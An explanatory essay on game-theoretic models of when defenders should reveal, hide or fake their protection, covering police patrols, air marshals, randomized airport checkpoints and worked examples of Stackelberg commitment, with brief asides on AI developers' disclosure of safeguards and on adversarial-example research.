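# Secrecy, disclosure and deception about defenses in attacker-defender games

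## What a defender can reveal, hide or fake

An attacker-defender game models a conflict in which a defender allocates protection and an attacker chooses whether, where or how to attack, each anticipating the other. Economists and computer scientists have applied such games to airport patrols, traffic policing, wildlife reserves and computer networks. The defender is commonly called "she" and the attacker "he". She has to decide how much protection to buy, where to put it and what to let him know about it.

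Police forces make that second decision when they choose whether to mark a patrol car. New Zealand Police put their first unmarked highway patrol cars on the road in November 2003, to catch more unsafe driving. *The use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (van Lamoen, 2026) explains that they later added 24 unmarked SUVs to a fleet of 57 unmarked cars, mostly sedans, because SUVs had become so common in the country that one more would attract little notice. Police want drivers to see marked cars, by contrast, and slow down. Some forces write the choice into policy. In St. Paul, Minnesota, *Visible and covert patrol* (City of St. Paul, 2019) makes open patrol the norm and permits covert patrol where a location has an unusual or continuing problem. *Reducing speeding via inanimate police presence* evaluated a cheaper option, a realistic cut-out of a police officer placed at the roadside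 with no real officer nearby.

Depending on the situation, a defender may do better by revealing her protection, hiding it or faking it. Publicity may deter attackers, or it may help them find weak points. Developers of AI models face a version of this problem when they decide how much to publish about their safeguards, which are measures such as classifiers, access controls and account monitoring that prevent or detect harmful use of a model.

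Whether a defender should reveal or hide its defenses depends partly on what it wants. In *Ambiguity and enforcement*, Calford and DeAngelo (2023) treat the choice between a marked and an unmarked police car as a choice to "reveal" or "shroud". They distinguish officers who want nobody to speed from officers who earn revenue by catching speeders, and the two may prefer opposite policies toward the same drivers.

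### Truth, silence and false signals

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) lets the defender give correct information about her allocation, incorrect information, or none. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) defines these options exactly. The defender picks a defense *d*, which is 0 if she spends on short-term measures such as police patrols and 1 if she invests in capital defenses that partly last into the next period. She also picks a signal *s*, which can be "0", "1" or S, for silence.

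- Truthful disclosure means that *s* matches *d*.
- Secrecy means that *s* is S.
- Deception means that she does send a "0" or a "1", and it does not match *d*.

A signal is true if it matches the real defense, regardless of what the attacker ends up believing. He may recognize that a false signal is false, and a true signal may still leave him badly wrong about everything it omits.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, start from a broader definition, taken from a philosopher, under which a person also deceives by intentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, so much secrecy counts as deception. They still keep an older distinction between "hiding the real" and "showing the false", which is close to Zhuang and Bier's distinction between secrecy and deception. A decoy, a worthless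 object made to look like a real target, shows the false. The unmarked police car gives a false signal if drivers take every plain car for a civilian one, but it is a case of secrecy if they know that some plain cars carry police, because its appearance then tells them next to nothing.

Under secrecy in this sense, the attacker usually still knows what the defender could have done and can consider why she is keeping quiet. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with Brown and colleagues' 2005 model of missile deployment, in which the attacker doesn't even know a secretive defender's options. Secrecy looks better against an attacker like that, so when a model favors secrecy, it is worth checking which kind of attacker it assumes.

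Signals also differ in cost. In their baseline case, Zhuang and colleagues make truthful disclosure free and set the cost of secrecy at 1 and deception at 2, because a deceiver must both hide the truth and spread a falsehood. They deliberately chose costs that favor honesty. If telling the truth were costly, it would be trivial to find defenders who preferred not to tell it.

### What there is to disclose

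A defender can decide separately whether to disclose that protection exists, how much of it there is, the rule she uses to deploy it, and its known weaknesses. The best choice for one need not be the best for another.

A defender can reveal that a defense exists without revealing exactly how much of it there is, as the US did with air marshals. In September 2003 the Homeland Security Department announced that thousands of marshals were flying on tens of thousands of flights a month. The Washington Times (2004) reported that a spokesman for the marshals refused to give the actual number because people could then work out the share of planes with a marshal on board. A hijacker who knows only that marshals exist has to treat any flight as possibly guarded. If he also knew how many there were, he could estimate the chance that a flight was guarded. If that chance were high, publishing the number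 might deter him more than just knowing that marshals exist, so the refusal makes most sense for a defender whose coverage is thin.

At the Los Angeles airport, the rule for scheduling patrols can be public because the schedule itself is random. Since August 2007, the airport's police have used a program called ARMOR to choose where to set up vehicle checkpoints and which terminals to patrol with dogs. It draws the schedule at random, with more weight on the more valuable targets. Television stations and newspapers covered the system, and *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports expert opinion that this visibility was a benefit. An attacker who has read about ARMOR still does not know which road has a checkpoint this afternoon. Before ARMOR, the police repeated a fixed sequence of checkpoints, so anyone who learned the rule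 also knew the schedule.

Some rules are unsafe to publish. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) bars release of the criteria US airport screeners use to select people and bags. A smuggler who knew the criteria could choose a courier who did not meet them. The risk of publishing a rule depends on how much it reveals about a particular case, and a rule that selects by lottery reveals little.

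Calford and DeAngelo's experimental game also separates disclosing the amount of monitoring from disclosing the rule for allocating it. An officer divides monitoring between two roads. Drivers always learn the total, and the officer decides whether they also learn the share on each road.

Known weaknesses are the remaining item. The case for secrecy looks simplest here, but secrecy is not automatically the better choice. The Code of Federal Regulations restricts disclosure of vulnerability assessments, screeners' test scores and performance data from screening equipment. According to *Sensitive Security Information*, a notice from the US Transportation Security Administration, adversaries could use such material to bypass or defeat security measures. An attacker who learns of a broken lock gains a way in, and not just a revised estimate of his odds, as he would from learning the number of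 guards. But disclosure also reaches people who can repair the lock.

### Who moves first, and who can see it

In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, and the follower sees that move and chooses his best response. The leader predicts how he would respond to each move she could make, then picks the one that leads to the best outcome for her. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Pawlick and colleagues note that security models often treat the defender as the leader, on the assumption that attackers observe the defender before they act.

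A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a Nash game, each player commits to a move without knowing the other's. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the players need not act at the same moment, as long as neither knows the other's decision when making their own, so game theorists can model secrecy as simultaneous play.

A small example shows why the difference matters. A warehouse holds goods worth 6. A guard costs the owner 1 a night and stops any theft. An attempted burglary costs the burglar 2, whether or not it succeeds.

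Suppose first that the burglar can see whether a guard is there. If there is no guard, he breaks in and gains 4 after his costs, and the owner loses 6. If there is a guard, he stays away and the owner pays only the guard's wage of 1, so she posts a guard every night.

If he cannot see whether a guard is there, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If he expected a guard every night, he would stay away, and she would be tempted to save the wage. If he expected none, he would come, and she would want the guard back. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose their actions at random with particular probabilities. She posts the guard on two nights in three, and he comes on one night in six. His expected gain from coming is then 6 × 1/3 − 2 = 0, the same as staying home. She pays 1 on a guarded night and expects to lose 6 × 1/6 = 1 on an unguarded one. Neither can do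 better by changing strategy alone, and her average cost is 1 a night, as before.

She can improve on both outcomes. Let her announce that a guard will be present on two nights in three, draw the nights by lot, and keep the roster to herself. The burglar again expects to gain nothing. Models of this kind usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent does whatever suits the defender, an assumption that Taylor and colleagues discuss under the name Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium. So he stays home, and she pays only 2/3 a night. (If the assumption seems too kind to her, she can guard very slightly more often.)

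The saving depends on the defender committing to her policy first, in a way the burglar can observe and believe. Convincing him is hard because each night's wage looks like waste once burglaries stop, and if he suspects that she will quietly drop the guard, he has no reason to be deterred by her announcement. In the usual security-game model, he can learn her policy by watching. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, describe the standard assumption that the attacker observes the daily allocations long enough to learn how likely each one is, but doesn't know the allocation on the day he strikes. They add that most such models take his ability to observe as given, although a real defender can often influence it.

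The burglar in the example is deterred, meaning he makes no attack because he expects too little from it. If there is an unguarded warehouse across the street, he may rob that one instead. This is displacement, the movement of an attack to another target, place, time or method. Calford and DeAngelo cite work on road checkpoints in India, where drivers learned the fixed locations and avoided them. The owner of the first warehouse may not care whether the burglar was deterred or displaced, but a police chief responsible for the whole street does. Counting attacks only at the protected site cannot distinguish the two.

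### What the attacker infers

So far the burglar has known everything about the owner except tonight's roster. Attackers often don't know other facts about the defender either, such as her strength, her costs or the value of what she protects. Game theorists call such a fact the defender's type. In a signaling game, a player who knows her own type sends a signal, and the other player updates his beliefs about her type before acting.

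If every type of defender sends the same signal, the types are pooling, and the attacker learns nothing from it. If each type sends a different signal, they are separating, and the attacker can tell exactly which type he faces. In intermediate cases, a signal shifts his belief but leaves him uncertain. Defenders can also pool through their actions. A defender who spreads her guards the same way whether or not a particular site is vulnerable gives no hint of which sites are vulnerable.

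Attackers also learn from attacking. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, the defender is either weak or strong, and the attacker initially thinks it 90% likely that she is weak. An attack succeeds with probability 1/3 against a weak defender and 1/5 against a strong one. After seeing the result, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update his belief that she is weak. He multiplies the probability of that result against a weak defender by his prior belief that she is weak, then divides by the total probability of the result.

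After a success: (0.90 × 1/3) ÷ (0.90 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 1/5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.94

After a failure: (0.90 × 2/3) ÷ (0.90 × 2/3 + 0.10 × 4/5) = 0.60 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.88

(The paper gives 0.93 for a success because its algorithm rounds down to the nearest hundredth.) Neither result changes his belief much, because attacks on either type usually fail. With these numbers, it would take thirteen failures in a row for him to think the strong type more likely than the weak one, whereas a separating signal would have revealed the type at once.

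### Kinds of evidence

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that an intuition does not, but it cannot show that attackers behave as assumed. The payoffs are a particular worry because, as Taylor and colleagues concede, game-theoretic models can be quite sensitive to errors in them. At Los Angeles airport, the modelers got the payoffs for ARMOR by questioning experts, though the system held up under the changes Taylor and colleagues tried.

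In experiments, people play the attacker, and researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as how much of the defense a subject can see. To test ARMOR's assumptions, researchers paid subjects to play a game about pirates and treasure. Unlike terrorists, who risk prison, these subjects risked only a smaller payment. *Security Applications*, a 2009 article on deployed systems like ARMOR, calls laboratory experiments "somewhat unsatisfying" because they leave out features of the real problem.

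Field studies have real offenders and real stakes, but the places that adopt a policy differ from those that do not. Calford and DeAngelo compared the share of unmarked police cars in 1,606 US cities with the cities' dependence on fines, but warned against drawing causal conclusions because each city's policy grows out of its own laws, history and institutions. Random assignment would help where it is permitted. Taylor and colleagues considered switching an airport's security system on and off on different days and judged the idea impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also point out a more basic problem, that measuring deterrence means counting attacks that did not happen.

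Interviews can reveal what offenders noticed and how they interpreted it, which other methods mostly miss. A burglar can say that he walked past a house because of a camera, but he may misremember or boast. Researchers also find most of their interviewees among people who were caught, and they rarely interview people who never offended because something deterred them.

Published records describe real cases, often in detail, but only cases that somebody detected. In January 2009 police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints. These finds are little evidence of whether the people carrying the guns planned an attack, and no evidence of how many others stayed away or took another road. AI companies' reports on misuse they have disrupted are also limited to detected cases, and the companies choose which of those to describe.

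## Models in which visible defenses deter attacks

The warehouse owner lost an average of 1 a night whether or not the burglar could see her guard, because the guard never failed. When protection is imperfect, visibility can reduce the defender's losses. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that a defender prefers to make her allocation public. In an earlier report with the same title, Bier (2005) explained the model to policymakers and gave several reasons why the result might not hold everywhere.

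### Two targets and one attacker

A defender has two assets. An attack on asset *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, which she can lower by spending money on defending that asset. A successful attack gives the attacker a gain of *aᵢ* and the defender a loss of *dᵢ*. He can attack only one asset, perhaps because the attempt would exhaust his resources or expose him. He sees both probabilities and attacks the asset with the higher expected gain, *aᵢpᵢ*.

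In this version the attacker always attacks something, so Bier adds an opportunity cost, *K*, which covers what he gives up by attacking: the price of the operation, the retaliation he expects, the foreign aid he would lose, or the chance to attack somebody else. If neither *a*₁*p*₁ nor *a*₂*p*₂ exceeds *K*, he does not attack. Halving both probabilities may therefore deter him, whereas without *K* it would not change his choice, because only their ratio would matter.

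The defender knows only a probability distribution over *a*₁ and *a*₂, and their values may differ a lot from her own losses. For example, a terrorist who wants to inspire supporters abroad may prefer a famous statue to a more damaging target that nobody abroad would recognize.

Bier also assumes that protection comes in any amount, that each extra dollar buys less safety than the last, and that no asset is ever perfectly safe. Under these assumptions the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes.

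### The argument for publicity

The case for disclosure takes four steps.

1. Suppose the attacker cannot see the defense. In equilibrium the defender chooses some *p*₁ and *p*₂, and he works out correctly what she has chosen and responds to it.
2. Now suppose he can see it. She is still free to choose the same *p*₁ and *p*₂.
3. If she does, he sees exactly what he would have guessed, so he acts as before and her expected loss is the same.
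4. She can also choose something else, and will do so only if it lowers her expected loss.

In these models, the defender does at least as well with visible defenses as with hidden ones, and any improvement comes from influencing the attacker. Hidden protection reduces the harm from an attack, but changing it cannot alter what the attacker does, because he never sees the change. Visible protection can also lead him to choose another target or not attack at all.

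Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, prove a general version of this result, provided that the attacker has a single best response to the defense she would choose in secret. If two responses tie for best, step 3 can fail, because he might pick the one that hurts her more once he sees the defense.

### One site and one guard

Suppose a successful attack on a site is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. Attacking costs the attacker 3. A guard costs the defender 2 and cuts an attack's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.2.

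If he can see whether the guard is there, her options are:

- **No guard.** He expects 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so he attacks, and she expects to lose 5.
- **Guard.** He expects 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so he stays away, and she pays 2.

She posts the guard, at a total cost of 2.

If he cannot see the guard, no pair of fixed choices is stable, for the same reason as at the warehouse. Let *g* be the probability that she posts a guard and *q* the probability that he attacks. He will randomize only if attacking is worth exactly as much to him as staying home:

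10 × [0.2*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*)] − 3 = 0, so 2 − 3*g* = 0 and *g* = 2/3

She will randomize only if her expected cost is the same with a guard as without one. With a guard she pays 2 and loses another 0.2 × 10 = 2 if he attacks. Without one she loses 5 if he attacks:

2 + 2*q* = 5*q*, so *q* = 2/3

Her expected loss is 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.33 either way. Secrecy therefore raises her expected loss by 1.33, which equals her expected loss from attacks on the guarded site, 2 × 2/3. The warehouse guard stopped every theft, so the owner had no such loss to avoid.

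Visibility also makes guards worth hiring at higher prices. Suppose the guard cost 4. She wouldn't hire a hidden guard, because the guard and an attack together would cost her 6, compared with 5 for an attack on an unguarded site. She would hire a visible one, because it would prevent the attack and her total cost would be 4. In this example, a hidden guard is worth hiring at prices up to 3 and a visible one at prices up to 5.

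*Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) derives the same pattern for an operator with many facilities and an attacker who can hit one of them. When defense is cheap, the operator can deter every attack with the same effort she would have made in secret, simply by letting the attacker see it first. At intermediate costs she has to make more effort than she would in secret, but she still deters every attack. When defense is expensive, moving first gains her nothing. (What the attacker observes in this model is the probability that she secures each facility.)

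### An attacker who can try harder

Zhuang and Bier let the attacker choose how much effort to put in. In their numerical examples, the probability of damage is *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + 1)], where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the defender's investment. Each unit of effort or investment costs 1.

Suppose damage is worth 25 to the attacker and is a loss of 500 to the defender. If the attacker cannot see the defender's investment, she spends about 1.27, he exerts an effort of about 0.11, and her expected total cost is about 3.65. If he can see it, an investment of 1.5 removes his reason to attack, so her total cost is 1.5.

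The result is different if damage is worth 500 to him. Deterring him would take an investment of 49, which is more than it would save her. Her best visible investment is 11.5, the same as her best hidden one, and it provokes him to raise his effort from about 6.1 against an undefended target to 12.5. The probability of damage still falls from 8.6% to 5%, but a defender who expected his effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3%.

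Zhuang and Bier plot six combinations of stakes, and visibility changes the outcome in only one. They chose the six to illustrate different kinds of equilibrium, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often visibility matters. Still, a defender who does "at least as well" with visible defenses may well do no better than with hidden ones. In these examples, visibility helps only where the defender has the resources to deter the attacker completely.

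### Where the argument breaks down

Bier lists several situations in which a defender might prefer secrecy, and each one undermines a particular step of the argument.

Step 2 requires that the defender could also make her secret choice openly. This requirement can fail with air marshals, because one marshal cannot be split between flights. Suppose a defender has one marshal for two identical flights, with the same payoffs as at the guarded site. If the attacker can see which flight has the marshal, he boards the other, and she expects to lose 5. If he cannot see this and each flight is equally likely to have the marshal, his attack succeeds with probability 0.35 and she expects to lose 3.5. If attacking cost him 4 instead of 3, secrecy would deter him but publishing the roster would not. To get the same result with a public policy, she would have to announce the odds and still hide the roster.

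Bier notes that visibly armed marshals might be the better deterrent if the government could afford to put them on every flight. The difficulty can also arise with defenses that are divisible, whenever a little protection achieves almost nothing and a larger amount achieves a lot.

Step 3 assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the defense except his chance of success. He may also learn what is worth attacking. For example, a thief faces ten identical storerooms, one of which holds goods worth 10 to him. A break-in costs him 1 and succeeds half the time. Picking a door blindly brings him 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, less than the cost, so he stays home. A visible guard at the right door cuts his chance of success to 0.2 but shows him where to go. A break-in there brings him 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, more than the cost, so he breaks in. The defender might do better to hide her guards,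 or to post some at doors she doesn't care about. This exception matters much less for famous buildings than for targets that attackers can't already identify as valuable, such as one confidential file that hackers are searching for on a company's network.

Some attackers prize a target because it is well defended. Bier's examples are hackers who take pride in breaking into the US Department of Defense and terrorists who would get more publicity from hitting the Pentagon than a soft target. For such an attacker, *aᵢ* rises as *pᵢ* falls, but the rise must be large to defeat deterrence. At the guarded site, the prize would have to rise from 10 to more than 15 before an attack became worthwhile. Bier does not estimate how many attackers think this way.

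Step 4 assumes that the defender chooses well. If she has protected minor assets and left major ones exposed, publicizing her defenses steers attackers toward the major ones, so she may prefer to keep quiet. Bier's account of US security spending suggests the worry is realistic. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness grants, and a separate program meant for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county in Washington state said the county was receiving equipment it would not use and that Seattle needed more. Secrecy is a poor remedy, though, because it leaves the major assets exposed to anyone who discovers the weakness and makes it harder for the public to notice the mistake.

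The argument also depends on the attacker seeing the defense accurately. Bier considers this assumption reasonable for expensive construction but less so for measures at short-lived events. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* cites earlier work in which the first mover's advantage disappears once the second player's observation contains some error. An attacker who is already sure of what the defender has done may dismiss a conflicting observation as a mistake, in which case her actual choice has no influence on him, as in the game where defenses are secret.

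Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a case where disclosure can only hurt the defender. An attacker alters an image, too slightly for people to notice, so that an AI model misclassifies it. The attacker prepares the image on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when the substitute and the target were both defended against such attacks or both undefended. On the ImageNet collection of images, for example, attacks on defended models lowered accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points with a defended substitute and 1.7 with an undefended one.

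Fenaux and colleagues then compared a game in which the attacker knows whether the target is defended with one in which he does not. The attacker always attacks, so disclosure cannot deter him, and because he gains exactly what the defender loses, knowing more can never hurt him. The measured benefit was tiny. When he could choose the best of the nine attacks, knowing was worth 0.18 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10, another image collection. This is probably in part because he could guess whether the target was defended. On CIFAR-10, defended models did better on average whichever substitute he used, so a sensible defender would defend.

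### Attackers the defender has misjudged

In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender prefers to make her defenses public even though she is uncertain about the attacker's preferences. But she compares publicity and secrecy using her own beliefs about him, which may be badly wrong.

In *On the value of exposure and secrecy of defense system*, Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) found that when the government and a terrorist value targets differently, disclosure brings a considerable advantage only if the difference is fairly small, and none if it is large. A government that greatly underestimates the terrorist's valuations may waste money by overinvesting in the most valuable targets, while one that greatly overestimates them may suffer more damage because it left the less valuable targets undefended. In the version of the model with secret defenses, the government defends every target in equilibrium,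 which makes its defense less sensitive to mistakes about the terrorist.

This doesn't refute the copying argument, since a government could also spread its protection openly. But a government that trusts its beliefs will try to use visible protection to steer the attacker, and this may fail if it is wrong about what he wants. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when the defender has good intelligence about attackers' goals.

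Some attackers, whom Nikoofal and Gümüs call nonstrategic in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, choose a target without looking at the defenses. A defender facing a strategic attacker should spread her budget so that expected damage is equal across targets, but if the attacker is nonstrategic she should concentrate it on a few, because she has little influence over where he goes. Nikoofal and Gümüs conclude that knowing which kind of attacker she faces is worth more to her than knowing his favorite target. As evidence that nonstrategic attackers exist, they observe that New York and Boston, where the September 11 attacks and some of the hijackings took place, were among the top recipients of federal security grants between 2000 and 2008. This evidence is weak because most of those years came after the attacks.

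### Deterred or diverted

A visible defense that deters an attack may only move it to another target. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, found that well-protected computer systems can deter attackers by signaling their strength, because attackers who want money turn to less protected systems. Outside the models, Brandt and Sandler (2010) documented that terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often as governments improved the defense of official and military targets.

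Adding a second site to the guard example shows when displacement still leaves the defender better off. The second site is unguarded, an attack there also succeeds half the time, and success is worth 8 to the attacker. He prefers the first site until a visible guard appears there, then attacks the second, where he expects 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1. If the defender owns both sites, she avoids an expected loss of 5 at the first, but she pays the guard 2 and expects to lose half the damage a successful attack would do at the second. She gains only if that attack would do less than 6 in damage, so she is worse off with the guard if it would do 8.

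She can even protect one site too much. Suppose she would lose 12 from a successful attack on the second site, though it is still worth only 8 to him. If she drives him there, she expects to lose 6, before she pays for any guard. If she instead reduced his chance of success at the first site to just above 0.4, he would keep attacking it and she would expect to lose only a little over 4. This is why Bier's defender sometimes refuses extra security at one site even when it is free.

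Separate owners have no reason to forgo a guard. If the second site belongs to a neighbor who would lose 8 from a successful attack, the first owner pays 2 to avoid a loss of 5, and the neighbor now expects to lose 4. Their combined losses, including the price of the guard, rise from 5 to 6. The neighbor then has a reason to buy a guard too. Bier describes the result as a "security race", in which owners spend more in total than a single defender of all the sites would. A company may therefore benefit from advertising its defenses even when the public does not.

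Raising *K* avoids this problem because it makes every target less attractive. If an attack in the two-site example cost 4.5 instead of 3, the attacker would still attack the first site when it was unguarded, but a visible guard there would deter him from attacking either site, since the second would no longer be worth attacking. Bier suggests that when there are too many valuable targets to guard, defenders may do better to raise the cost of attacking, for instance through intelligence work that catches attackers before they strike.

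## Announcing the odds of protection while hiding the schedule

A defender who has to hide her schedule, as in the example of the single air marshal, can still publish the odds of protection. Publishing them saved the warehouse owner a third of her costs, and it saves more at a site where the guard sometimes fails.

### What a believed policy is worth

In the guarded-site example, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. An attempt costs him 3, and a guard costs her 2 and cuts his chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. If she posts the guard with probability *g*, he expects to gain 2 − 3*g* by attacking, which is negative once *g* exceeds 2/3. She therefore commits publicly to a probability just above 2/3, chooses the guarded nights at random and keeps them secret. He stays away, and her average cost is about 1.33 a night, compared with 2 for a permanent visible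 guard and 3.33 for secrecy without a commitment.

The defender posts the guard about equally often with and without the commitment. Without it, she pays the same 1.33 in wages and loses another 2 to attacks, because the attacker comes on two nights in three and does 3 in damage per attempt on average. Those attacks are then her only reason to keep paying the guard, whereas a commitment lets her keep the guard without being attacked.

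All of this depends on how often he believes she guards. Suppose she guards 70% of nights but he thinks she guards only 60%. He expects to gain 0.2 by attacking, so he does, and she pays 1.4 in wages and loses 2.9 in damage. The total, 4.3, is more than she would lose with a permanent guard or with no commitment at all. She can allow for such errors by guarding 90% of nights. This costs 1.8, still less than a permanent guard, and deters anyone whose estimate is up to 23 percentage points too low.

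### Why committing to odds does not hurt

A defender can always announce the odds that she would have used in secret, so the copying argument for visible defenses works here. It failed for the air marshal because a marshal can't be split between planes, but she can divide probabilities as finely as she likes. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. She also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

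Their result is for two players, and they found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. A defender who faces several independent attackers, or who shares a street with other owners, therefore cannot assume the benefit.

A slight shift in the odds generally resolves ties, as it did at the warehouse. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that commitment has a practical advantage because the attacker needs to know only the announced odds. Without an announcement, he has to work out the defender's odds from her payoffs, which he may not know.

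Their main question was what a defender should do if she cannot tell whether the attacker has been watching. In their model she has a fixed number of guards and he attacks one target. Suppose that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. They proved that any policy that is optimal against an attacker who has learned the odds is then also a Nash equilibrium policy against one who has not, so she can use the same odds in either case. The checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each covers a single target.

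Air marshals don't satisfy this condition because they have to fly complete tours. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in flights 3 and 4. He gains 5 from attacking flight 1 if there is no marshal aboard and 2 if there is one. For flight 2, he gains 4 if there is no marshal and 3 if there is one. The defender strongly prefers that he attack flight 1.

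If the marshal is on the first tour with probability *p*, the attacker expects 5 − 3*p* from flight 1 and 4 − *p* from flight 2. He prefers flight 2 as soon as *p* exceeds 1/2. A defender who can commit therefore sends the marshal on the first tour half the time and wastes the other half on flights that nobody would attack. Her payoff is 9.5. If he cannot see her policy, the waste gains her nothing, so she always guards the first tour. He works this out and attacks flight 2, and her payoff is −2. (In principle the marshal could travel as a civilian on flight 1 and protect only flight 2, but he would have to sit still during a hijacking and the attacker would have to believe that he would.)

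In random games that broke the condition, the two policies still coincided almost every time. They differed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker can hit two of them. If the most sensitive target is attacked, she loses 11 without a guard there and 10 with one. At each of the other two, she loses 3 without a guard and nothing with one. If she can commit to announced odds, she guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, which deters the attacker from hitting it. He attacks the other two, and she loses 5 on average. If she keeps the odds secret, guarding the sensitive target can't deter him and would reduce her loss from an attack there by only 1, so she never guards it. The attacker then always hits it along with one of the others, and she loses 12.5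 on average.

### Hiding how many patrols there are

Police forces use plainclothes officers, which is puzzling if announcing the odds of protection does not hurt the defender. One explanation, from Guo, An and colleagues (2017) in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, is that the defender may also have private information about how many patrols she has. In their model, she can disguise some patrols but cannot pretend to have more than she does.

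A police station protects districts A, B and C. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. If an attack on A or B succeeds, the attacker gains 12 and the station loses 12. For C, the gain and loss are 2. If a patrol is in the district he attacks, both sides get 0.

Suppose first that the station reveals how many patrols it has and commits to the odds for each district.

- **With one patrol**, it covers A half the time and B half the time, and the attacker gains 6 on average.
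- **With two patrols**, it covers A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. He expects 12 × 1/8 = 1.5 from A or B and 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from C, so the station's payoff is −1.5.

Now suppose that on two-patrol days the station puts one patrol in plain clothes, covers both A and B, and leaves C empty. The attacker sees one patrol every day and thinks there is a 50% chance of a second. Attacking A or B gains him 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on two-patrol days, an average of 3, which is better than the 2 he would get from C. So he attacks A or B, and on two-patrol days he always meets a patrol. The station then gets 0 instead of −1.5 on two-patrol days, and still gets −6 on one-patrol days.

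Guo and colleagues then change one number, so that the station gains 8 when a patrol meets the attacker in C. The attacker's payoffs stay the same. Under the committed odds he is still indifferent among the districts, so he is assumed, as usual, to choose the one best for the station, which is now C. The station's expected payoff is 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. Hiding a patrol still gives it 0, because the attacker still goes to A or B.

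| Payoff to the two-patrol force | Reveals both patrols and commits to odds | Hides one patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | −1.5 | 0 |
| Meeting the attacker in C is worth 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The original game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Guo and colleagues' first comparison theorem shows that in every zero-sum game in their model, a defender does at least as well in any equilibrium with hiding as she would by revealing her strength and committing, however many patrols she has. Commitment doesn't help her in such a game because there is no outcome both sides prefer that she could steer the attacker toward. Hiding her strength can help because the attacker has to respond to an average of the forces he might face, and she gains from any mistake he makes against the real one.

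A second theorem holds for any payoffs, provided that the possible forces are close enough in size for the attacker to consider the same targets against each of them. There is then an equilibrium in which hiding is no better for the defender than commitment, whichever of those forces she has. The attacker's choice of targets is already a best response to every possible force, so she gains nothing by confusing him about the size of hers. There may be other equilibria.

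To find out when secrecy beats commitment, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and between one and eight patrols. They built the defender's payoffs by mixing the exact opposite of the attacker's payoffs with random numbers. Secrecy did better on average only when the exact opposite made up more than about 93% of the mix. They argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would explain why secrecy and commitment coexist in practice, but they concede that each side may ignore the other's costs. Such costs matter a good deal at the guarded site, where the attacker spends 3 on every attempt and the defender gains nothing from that spending, so both are better off if he doesn't attack.

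The comparison does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir, because "commitment" here also means revealing the number of patrols. A station could instead publish a single rule for all days, under which one patrol wears uniforms and any second patrol wears plain clothes. In the original game it would lose 3 on average, the same as when it hides the number of patrols and less than the 3.75 it loses when it reveals the number each day.

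### Publishing where enforcement will be

A defender who has published the odds of protection can also reveal which locations the draw selected. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when this improves deterrence, using the policing of speeders as a metaphor for school exams. He found that enforcers should announce their locations if they lack the capacity to deter people everywhere, and otherwise keep them secret. Similarly, teachers should announce the exact content of a test to students who find learning difficult, since the threat of being tested on anything would not motivate them to study.

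Suppose speeding is worth $20 a mile to drivers on a ten-mile road, and the fine is $100. If three patrols each cover a mile and drivers don't know which miles, the expected fine is $30 a mile, so drivers keep to the limit along the whole road. Announcing the three locations would leave seven miles free for speeding. With only one patrol at an unknown location, the expected fine is $10 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing its location would at least slow them down for one mile.

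The police do better than with either option if they announce only that the patrol is somewhere in a particular four-mile stretch. A speeder there expects to pay $25 a mile, and drivers slow down for all four miles. The police can concentrate enforcement in time as well as in space. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policy for police with various objectives.

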